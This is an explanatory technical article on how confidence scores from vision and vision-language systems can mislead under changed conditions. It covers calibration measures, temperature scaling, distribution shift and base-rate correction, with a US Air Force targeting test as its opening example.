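# When an autonomous system should not trust its own vision: confidence, context and calibration

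## What a vision system reports, and when the report misleads

Cars, aircraft, robots and weapons can carry software that recognises objects in images from a camera or another sensor. The software usually gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which other software uses to decide, for example, whether a car should brake or whether a person should review an image. A score of 0.9 should mean that about nine in ten answers with that score are right. Whether it does depends on how closely current conditions match those the developers prepared the system for, and the score can stay high even when conditions no longer match.

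An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets had this problem. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a December 2021 account of a test of the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program first received data from a sensor looking at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile, then from a second sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. On the second sensor's data, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

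Defense One's report gives little beyond this. It doesn't identify the program, the type of sensor or the number of images the testers used, and it defines neither percentage. The 90% could be the average score on the new images, or a success rate carried over from the old ones. The 25% could be the share of the program's detections that were real missiles, or the share of real missiles that it detected. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account doesn't show how much the angle alone mattered. A 2026 Air Force Times article made the claim stronger by describing 25% accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. The case illustrates a failure but is a weak measurement of it.

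Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, is less sure that data is the whole problem. Cummings calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions "outside a narrow set of assumptions", such as snow on lane markings or a branch across a traffic sign. Developers usually respond by collecting more pictures, but every new sensor and every new set of conditions then needs its own collection. This is harder for armies than for carmakers, because pictures of foreign missiles from many angles are scarce. Simpson worried less about the program's low accuracy than about its confidence. If its confidence scores had dropped along with its accuracy, the program could have passed the new images to an analyst.

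### From image to action

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class on a fixed list, such as *launcher*, *truck* and *empty ground*. Its input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. A neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose settings are learned from examples, turns this grid into one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest one.

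To get from logits to a confidence score, most classifiers apply the softmax function. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the softmax output for class $k$ is

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

and the confidence score is the largest of these outputs, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it. Say the logits are 4.0 for launcher, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for empty ground. Their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so the classifier reports "launcher, 0.90".

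Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −6.0, −8.5 and −9.5 produce the same 0.90. The outputs also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Given a photograph of a cow, the softmax still divides all its confidence among launcher, truck and empty ground, and the highest score can't be below one third. The softmax only ranks the listed answers against each other, and its outputs can't show that none of them fits.

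The formula also does not make 0.90 a probability of being right. Such a probability describes a whole set of pictures, and people check it by counting how many predictions are correct. For example, Guo and colleagues write that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A classifier that passes this check over a stated set of cases is well calibrated, which training alone does not guarantee.

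Downstream software then compares the score with a threshold. Suppose that a correct action gains 1 unit and a mistaken one loses 9. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting gains $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$ units on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. So the designer sets the threshold at 0.9. If the answers above the threshold are right only 25% of the time, as in the Air Force test, each action loses 6.5 units on average. The rule and the threshold are sound, and the loss comes entirely from using a score that no longer matches the probability of being right.

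Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The classifier belongs to the "understand" stage. The planning software in the "decide" stage works from the classifier's output, so an error in the score passes to later stages with no obvious sign that it is wrong.

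### Objects that get no score

A classifier is designed on the assumption that there is something to name. A car or a drone usually needs an object detector, which also has to find the objects. The detector outputs a list of boxes on the image, each with a class label and a score.

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in two widely used designs. A network extracts visual features from the pixels, and the detector proposes regions that might hold an object. For a 640-by-480-pixel image, Faster R-CNN proposes 1,000 regions, while RetinaNet treats all 163,206 boxes in a dense grid as proposals. One component then adjusts the edges of each box while another scores its contents against every target class and a "background" class. The detector discards boxes in which no target class scores above a minimum. Many of the remaining boxes cover the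 same object, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily.

A detector can miss an object at several stages. Perhaps no proposal covers it, or the adjustment moves a good box off it. The classifier may confuse it with another class or with the background. The final clean-up can also lose an object by keeping a badly placed box with a score of 0.9 and deleting a well-placed one with a score of 0.7. Miller and colleagues attribute that loss to calibration, since the worse box has the higher score.

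When the detector takes a pedestrian for background, the planner receives nothing, as it would on an empty road, rather than a low score that might make it cautious. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call such cases silent failures and measure how common they are for YOLOv8, a popular detector. At a minimum score of 0.5, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It therefore missed about 3,850 of the 10,777 people marked in the test photographs. The average fell to 29.1% across six collections of unusual images, but the rate varied widely, with 9.5% for tattoos, 24.9% for sketches, and 66.1% for pictures taken in rain, snow or fog, slightly higher than on COCO.

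Standard measures can hide which objects a detector missed. *Precision* is the share of reported objects that are real, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector reports. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene from KITTI, a driving dataset, in which a detector reported five objects, all correctly. Precision was 100%, but the scene held nine objects, so recall was 56%. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist.

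If the 25% counted missiles found and the 90% described only the reports the program made, the two Air Force figures measure different things and needn't conflict. Simpson's phrase "confidently wrong" suggests that both figures concern the same answers, but the account doesn't make this clear.

One missed detection rarely matters, because a car's software keeps a record of what it detected a moment ago. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The tracker, the component that follows objects from image to image, loses the stopped car after 9 misses in a row, and given the physics of the scenario, 5 more misses lead to a crash. At an assumed ten images a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

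### When the data in use differs from the data in development

Developers work with three sets of pictures, each picture labelled with the right answer. They fit the network to the training data, then adjust its scores using the calibration data, which they keep out of training. They use the test data only to measure the result. This procedure relies on an assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that all the sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of picture in the same proportions. The pictures a system receives in service may come from a different distribution, and they have no labels.

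*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines distribution shift as any case where $P(x, y)$ in use differs from $P(x, y)$ in training. Here $P(x, y)$ is how often an image $x$ occurs with the correct label $y$.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed images (covariate shift) | which images occur | the right label for a given image | a model trained on daytime pictures runs at night |
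| Changed class frequencies (label shift, or prior probability shift) | how common each class is | what members of each class look like | launchers are half of the training pictures and 1% of those in use |
| Changed meaning of a label (concept shift) | the right label for a given image | which images occur | new rules ban an item that a baggage scanner learned to pass |
| New classes (semantic shift) | the set of things that can appear | the classifier's list of answers | a car built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign |

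A change in class frequencies is the easiest to overlook, because each picture still looks normal. Suppose a score of 0.90 for "launcher", or odds of 9 to 1, was accurate when half of the pictures showed launchers. If only one picture in a hundred shows a launcher in use, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, and the true probability is about 8%. The classifier still reports 0.90, because neither the picture nor the network has changed.

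Hodge and colleagues list several causes of distribution shift, including blurred lenses, sensor mountings that work loose and vibrate, more fog than the designers planned for, and the import to Britain of a car designed for American roads. Large general-purpose models face the same problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies the shifts that affect them as covariate, label or concept shift, and gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that may still say the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

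The names in the table are less settled than they look. Three of them can apply to a change of camera angle, which Simpson described. The change counts as covariate shift if what matters is that a missile seen from above is still a missile. Hodge and colleagues list it among the causes of semantic shift, a term that *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves for classes absent from training. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems where the input determines the label from problems where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. If we treat a picture as caused by the object, like a symptom, their definitions make the new angle a concept shift. It is safest to ask what changed and what stayed the same. Several changes may also happen at once, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they considered it impossible to solve cases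 where both the inputs and their relation to the labels change.

### Two meanings of "context"

When people say that a vision system "lost the context", they may mean the image context, which is everything around the object in the picture, including the background, the type of scene and the other objects. Image context is often useful. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, notes that people use an object's surroundings to identify it when it is half hidden, and that computer vision tries to do the same.

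Operating context is the set of conditions in which the system works, such as place, weather, light, viewpoint and sensor. Engineers specify the conditions they are prepared to vouch for as the system's operational design domain. A draft of the United Nations rules on automated driving, as summarised by the law firm Sidley, required manufacturers to specify geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. Staying inside that domain helps, but the system's confidence scores can still be wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the domain but appears in too few training pictures for the model to learn it.

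The Air Force test probably changed both the operating context and the image context. The near-vertical view and the second sensor belong to the operating context. Showing several missiles instead of one changed the image context, because it changed what surrounded each missile. These changes need different remedies, since varying the backgrounds in the training pictures does not help with a camera angle those pictures lack.

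### Advice and action

A misleading score does less damage when a person also checks the image. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The same figures put Maven's accuracy at less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An analyst who opens the image can still catch many of those errors. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the paper said it leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator.

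Without a person to check the system's output, the confidence score also has to serve as the check. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Under these regulations, the system handles all driving tasks, including steering and braking. Guo and colleagues had said that such a car should rely more on other sensors for braking when its detection network can't confidently determine whether something is in the way. That works only if the network's confidence falls when its detections become less reliable. Hodge and colleagues add that more autonomous systems tend to operate in less predictable surroundings, so the systems with the least human backup are also the most likely to encounter something new.

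The line between advising and acting is not always clear, because a person who accepts any output with a confidence score of 0.9 adds little protection. Cummings points to drivers who died using Tesla's Autopilot, a driving aid that required their supervision, because they didn't realise they still had to use their own judgement.

The Air Force testers could measure their program's errors because they knew the correct answers. A system in service doesn't know the correct answers, and it computes a score of 0.90 the same way whether or not that number is accurate. How can it detect that its scores are no longer accurate?

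## Calibration: matching confidence to accuracy

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Engineers measure it before the system enters service, using pictures whose labels they know.

Weather forecasters were the first to work on calibration. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it then rained. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23% of the time, so those forecasts were about right. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those were slightly low.

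A single forecast can't pass or fail this check. One dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since it allows for one dry day in five. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, used to explain that an 80% forecast means rain should fall on about 80% of days "when the weather conditions are like tomorrow's", a phrase that specifies which days to count.

For a classifier, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

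$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the class the model outputs, $Y$ is the correct class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence score. This means that among cases with a score of $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct.

This definition covers only the top answer and pools all the classes. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 100 "launcher" answers and 100 "truck" answers, and 80 of the launchers and all of the trucks are right. Together, 180 of the 200 answers are right, or 90%, so the classifier meets the definition. But its launcher answers are wrong 20% of the time, twice the rate that the score implies. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists stricter definitions, including one that requires confidence to match accuracy for each predicted class separately.

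### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Two pictures rarely get exactly the same score, so testers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
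| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. The 0.70 bin is on the diagonal, but the 0.95 bin is below it, so the model is overconfident there. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only three pictures.

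Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the bin sizes into account. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example this is 0.06 + 0, or 0.06. The absolute value stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. If 34 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 had been right, average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 0.85, but ECE would be 0.12, because one bin would be overconfident by 0.10 and the other underconfident by 0.15.

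Whether an ECE of 0.06 is harmless depends on where the gap between confidence and accuracy lies. A system that acts only when its confidence is above 0.9, gaining 1 unit when right and losing 9 when wrong, uses only the 0.95 bin. Those answers are right 85% of the time, so the system loses half a unit per action on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

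### Accuracy and ranking are different things

Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance in every match. If home teams win 60% of matches, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know about a particular match. Similarly, a classifier that is right 92% of the time could assign a confidence of 0.92 to every answer. Its ECE would be zero, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept all its mistakes.

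This classifier cannot rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

A real model can come close to the constant forecaster. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn shapes, it was right 92.0% of the time with an ECE of 0.025, which looks excellent. But its AUROC was 0.517, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

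A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half of its answers are right, and it scores the right ones 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95. Its ECE is 0.48. This model is much easier to fix than one that gives every answer the same score, because a threshold of 0.97 separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which no adjustment to a constant score can do.

Engineers sometimes have to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compares such models by assuming that a model can abstain, or decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, and that a wrong answer carries a larger one. In the main comparison, the more accurate model had the lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. But its accuracy advantage was large, at 0.08, and the other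 model's ECE was better by only 0.009. The result would not apply to a model whose scores are off by 0.3.

### What proper scoring rules add

Since ECE can be zero for a useless forecaster, testers also use measures that reward informative scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the event really has probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average Brier score is

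$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is zero only when $p = q$. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

If home teams have a 90% chance of winning in half of the matches and a 30% chance in the other half, the football forecaster who always says 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who says 90% and 30% in the right matches gets 0.15. Both have an ECE of zero. Shaker and Hüllermeier call the difference of 0.09 grouping loss, the loss from giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Their breakdown of the expected score has two other parts, the loss from miscalibration and the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

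Log loss, another strictly proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the total.

Scoring rules such as the Brier score combine calibration with accuracy, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the score either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 language models on 200 text questions, and the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing.

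### How the bins distort ECE

ECE depends on the bins the tester chooses, and wide bins hide errors. In the variant above, where the ECE was 0.12, putting all 100 predictions into one bin reduces it to zero because the overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, since each holds too few predictions to measure accuracy well. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every prediction a score of 0.8 and each bin holds ten predictions, an average of eight per bin are right, but often it's seven or nine. The expected gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10, so the measured ECE is also about 0.10, even though the true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 predictions per bin, it falls to about 0.01. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model got a worse ECE than a mediocre one.

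Minderer and colleagues show that this second bias also depends on accuracy. Chance variation within a bin is largest when about half of the answers are right, so less accurate models get a bigger artificial penalty. Within one family of image models, the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending only on the number of bins.

This makes it risky to compare ECE values between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. A careful report gives the number of bins, the number of predictions and a Brier score or log loss, neither of which needs bins.

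### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for miscalibration changes one number. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

1. Take the logits of a trained network, say 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounded), so the confidence score is 0.87.
2. Divide the logits by a temperature of 2, which gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax now gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
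3. The largest logit is still the largest, so the label doesn't change, and neither does the network's accuracy. Only the confidence has fallen, from 0.87 to 0.67.

To find $T$, engineers run the finished network on the calibration data and search for the value that gives the lowest log loss. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The search takes a fraction of a second.

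Guo and colleagues tried this on a 110-layer network and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers instead of a single number, raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. With 100 classes, that matrix has 10,000 entries, too many to learn from a small calibration set.

In the worked example, which has two classes, no single temperature can reduce ECE to zero. A temperature of 1.7 lowers the 0.95 scores to the correct 0.85, but it also lowers the 0.70 scores, which were already correct, to 0.62. ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.03.

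NASA has used temperature scaling in a public search engine for pictures from Mars. *Mars Image Content Classification* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the networks that label the pictures. The search engine shows only labels with a score of at least 0.9. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the network for the Curiosity rover's pictures from 0.142 to 0.08. On test pictures, the accuracy of the displayed labels rose from 87.2% to 90.3%, but the system withheld 51.8% of its labels instead of 36.2%. The team accepted this in order to show users only highly reliable labels, but withholding half of a car's detections could be dangerous.

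### Are deep networks overconfident?

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to overconfidence in 2017. On CIFAR-100, they compared a 110-layer network with LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Across most of their datasets and networks, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.04 and 0.10 before any correction.

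Their explanation is that training lowers log loss on the training pictures, and once the network classifies nearly all of those correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose, because the network was getting worse at estimating probabilities even as it classified more accurately. Deeper and wider networks tended to have higher ECE, as did networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it.

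Minderer and colleagues repeated the exercise four years later with 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for accurate networks to be badly calibrated. Some of the newest designs, including the Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. More training data did not account for this. In one family, using 300 million pictures instead of 1.3 million before the final training stage barely changed ECE after temperature scaling. The researchers suspected that network design mattered most.

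*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks were underconfident instead of overconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 against 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, 0.016 against 0.021. The comparison covers only six networks and can't separate the effects of design, data and training method. The ranking changed again on four sets of medical images, where networks that use convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, were better calibrated whatever their age.

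Hekler and colleagues point out that underconfidence may be the safer error in medicine, where a doubtful case goes to a doctor. In an object detector it can be dangerous, because the detector discards a real pedestrian whose score falls below the minimum.

Deep networks were generally overconfident in 2017, but that is no longer a safe assumption, so a buyer has to measure the calibration of the particular network.

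### Vision-language models

Vision-language models often have no fixed list of classes, so some testers compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Others ask the model to write its confidence as a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence.

Both can be badly miscalibrated. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) used word probabilities to measure the confidence of a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to run on small devices. On a standard set of questions about photographs, the model's confidence stayed at about 0.999, but 55.6% of its answers were right. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write their confidence as a number and found an ECE above 0.25 for most models in most tests. The exceptions were OpenAI's o3 and, less consistently, o4-mini, which can work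 with the image itself during their reasoning. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, o3 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, at 50.0% and 47.9%, but their ECEs were 0.242 and 0.485.

By mid-2026 the best models were much better calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-made. Among the 14 models they tested in June, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Five models released about a month later included GPT-5.6 Sol, whose gap was 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5, which was underconfident by 5.7 points. Both were also 8 to 9 points more confident when right than when wrong, while for most June models the difference was within 2 points.

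That study compares average confidence with average accuracy, so overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, as in the worked example. Fable 5 identified every AI-made portrait but labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-made. All of its "real" answers were therefore correct, while some of its "AI" answers were wrong, and the average gap does not show this difference.

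ECE is hard to interpret for these models because, when all of them are highly confident, it mostly measures their error rate. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a visual matching task. Ranking them by ECE almost exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward based on the Brier score, and its average ECE over 13 tests fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Part of that drop must come from its accuracy, which rose from 52% to 73% in the same training. AUROC also rose, from 0.52 to 0.76, so its confidence scores did become more informative.

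Good ECE and AUROC scores don't show whether a model's stated confidence reflects its reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the confidence a model states depends little on the reasoning it has just produced. A model can correct itself several times, reach a wrong answer and still state high confidence, and training for calibration sometimes made this worse. Reading the reasoning may therefore be of little help in judging whether to believe the stated confidence.

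### Objects the detector missed

ECE is calculated only from a detector's predictions, so it doesn't count the objects the detector misses. In the street scene from KITTI, a detector reported five objects correctly and missed four. If each report had a score of 0.95, the ECE would be 0.05, and it would still be 0.05 if the detector had missed forty. Raising the minimum score removes more boxes from the calculation, including any that contain real objects.

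Measuring calibration over every candidate box mostly hides missed objects. RetinaNet scores 163,206 boxes in a single image, and nearly all of them are empty background that it correctly scores near zero. Four missed objects would change an average over that many boxes by about 0.00002.

A tester can instead score every real object, assigning a confidence of 0 to each one the system missed. In the KITTI scene, this gives a Brier score of about 0.45 over the nine objects, compared with 0.0025 over the five reports. This version ignores false alarms, so it has to be used alongside a measure computed over the reports.

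To measure a detector's calibration, the tester also has to decide how much a predicted box must overlap an object to count as correct, since the two rarely match exactly. A looser rule counts more detections as correct without changing their confidence scores, so the same detector can look overconfident under a strict rule and underconfident under a loose one.

### Calibrated on which cases?

Calibration is defined using a probability over cases, so it is a property of a model together with a set of cases. The same Qwen3-VL-4B model had an ECE of 0.025 on CLEVR and 0.794 on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems of which it solved 17%. A model that gives a confidence of roughly 0.95 on every question would produce both results.

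Pooling different cases can hide miscalibration. If half of the test pictures come from clear days and half from fog, underconfidence on the clear days can offset overconfidence in the fog, so the pooled scores look well calibrated even though neither group's scores are.

The Mars classifier shows the effect in a carefully calibrated system. Wagstaff and colleagues fitted the temperature on Curiosity's pictures from Martian days 949 to 1920 and tested the classifier on those from days 1921 to 2224. With the same network, temperature and 0.9 threshold, 3.5% of the labels were wrong on the earlier pictures and 9.7% on the later ones, which the rover took after driving on to new ground.

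## The assumptions behind a confidence score

The Mars classifier's labels were wrong almost three times as often after the rover reached new ground, although its network, temperature and threshold had not changed. The same thing can happen to any confidence score, for these reasons:

1. A score reflects how often answers were right in a particular set of pictures.
2. How often they are right depends on the conditions that produced those pictures.
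3. A system in use can meet other conditions.

So a score can be wrong while the network, the software and the camera all work exactly as they did in testing.

Training ties a network's scores to past frequencies, because average log loss is lowest when each score equals the true frequency. A network that learned perfectly would therefore reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Temperature scaling then moves its scores towards the frequencies in the calibration data. Neither step uses information about the place where the system will work.

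Most engineers accept that conditions can change, but they disagree about whether developers can make the change harmless by collecting more varied data, using features that mean the same thing everywhere, or training a larger model. To judge these approaches, we need to know exactly what has to stay the same.

### Six assumptions

1. The true class is on the classifier's list. If it isn't, every possible answer is wrong, and no adjustment to the score can supply the missing label. The manual for Honda's CR-V, available on ManualsLib, warns that the car may display a traffic sign that doesn't exist when something nearby has a similar shape or colour.
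2. Class frequencies are unchanged. When an object becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of its reports, so scores for that object are too high.
3. Cameras and other equipment form images in the same way. A new lens, angle or scanner changes the pixels that a given object produces. Scores can then be off in either direction, and the classifier may also get worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.
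4. Surroundings predict objects as they did before. A network that has learned to associate boats with water may be too confident about a boat-shaped object on a lake and too doubtful about a boat on a trailer. Experiments on backgrounds measure how strong this effect is.
5. Errors in successive frames, or in different sensors, are independent. This matters when software combines several scores into one. If the errors have a common cause, the combined score is too high even when each separate score is accurate.
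6. The sensor works. Renault's *DETECTION OF ROAD SIGNS*, a page of its online handbook, lists a dirty windscreen, a camera blinded by the sun, and fog among the conditions in which its cars can't detect the speed limit. Those cases are fairly safe if the system reports nothing, but a smear that turns a 3 into an 8 can produce a confident wrong answer.

Several of these assumptions often fail at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) tests calibration on real changes in medical imaging. In its chest X-ray data, the scanner, the patients and the disease frequency all differ between the two sources. Correcting for disease frequency would not remove the scanner's effect.

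### When an object becomes rarer

The effect of class frequencies is the easiest to calculate. Take again a score of 0.90 for "launcher" that was accurate when half of the pictures showed one. Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with how common something is, gives the true probability when only 2% do:

1. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. In training, the odds of a launcher before anyone looked at the picture were 1 to 1. The picture itself must therefore have multiplied the odds by 9. This factor is the likelihood ratio: pictures like this one are nine times as common among launchers as among other things.
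2. At a base rate of 2%, the odds before looking are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
3. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 0.16.

The same result follows from counting. Say that this score goes to 45% of launchers and 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 pictures with 200 launchers, it goes to 90 launchers and 490 other things, so 90 of the 580 reports are right. For any score $p$, training frequency $\pi$ and new frequency $\pi'$, the corrected probability is

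$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

A system that should act only when the probability of being correct is at least 90% would now need an uncorrected score of about 0.998, because the likelihood ratio has to be 441 instead of 9.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three datasets, none of which contained images. Average precision was 0.955 on the two datasets where real events made up 100% and 82% of the cases, but precision was only 0.183 on the third, where they made up 10.5%. Bayes' rule had predicted 0.177 for the third from the detector's known false alarm rate. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two datasets could truthfully have reported about 95% precision, roughly five times its precision on the third.

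Developers can cause this mismatch themselves by collecting extra pictures of a rare object so that the network has enough to learn from. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for finding early cancer in the oesophagus, lists selective sampling and the seasons among the common causes. Developers need to correct the threshold and the way they measure performance, as well as the scores.

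Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a simple way to adjust a classifier's outputs when class frequencies change, without retraining it. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a medical use of the same idea, a web tool that estimates whether an infection will resist an antibiotic and lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate to adjust the estimates. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking of patients. It is valid only if resistant infections look the same in the data at every hospital, and treatable ones do too, so that each patient's likelihood ratio stays the same.

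The correction also needs an accurate starting score. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that modern networks often don't produce one, and they get better results by calibrating first. If the 0.90 in the example should have been 0.80, the true likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability at a 2% base rate is about 8%, about half of what the formula gives from 0.90.

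### When several frames agree

Software that processes video can check an answer against later frames. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes a speed-sign reader that raises its confidence when it finds the same sign at nearly the same place in the following frames. How much confidence should rise depends on what causes the errors.

Suppose that each frame has a 10% chance of being misread. If the errors are independent, three frames in a row are all wrong 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If the errors always have a common cause, such as a sticker on the sign, all three are wrong 10% of the time. Even slight dependence matters. If the three frames share a single outcome in one case out of ten and are independent in the other nine, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 1.1% of cases, which is eleven times the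 rate for independent errors.

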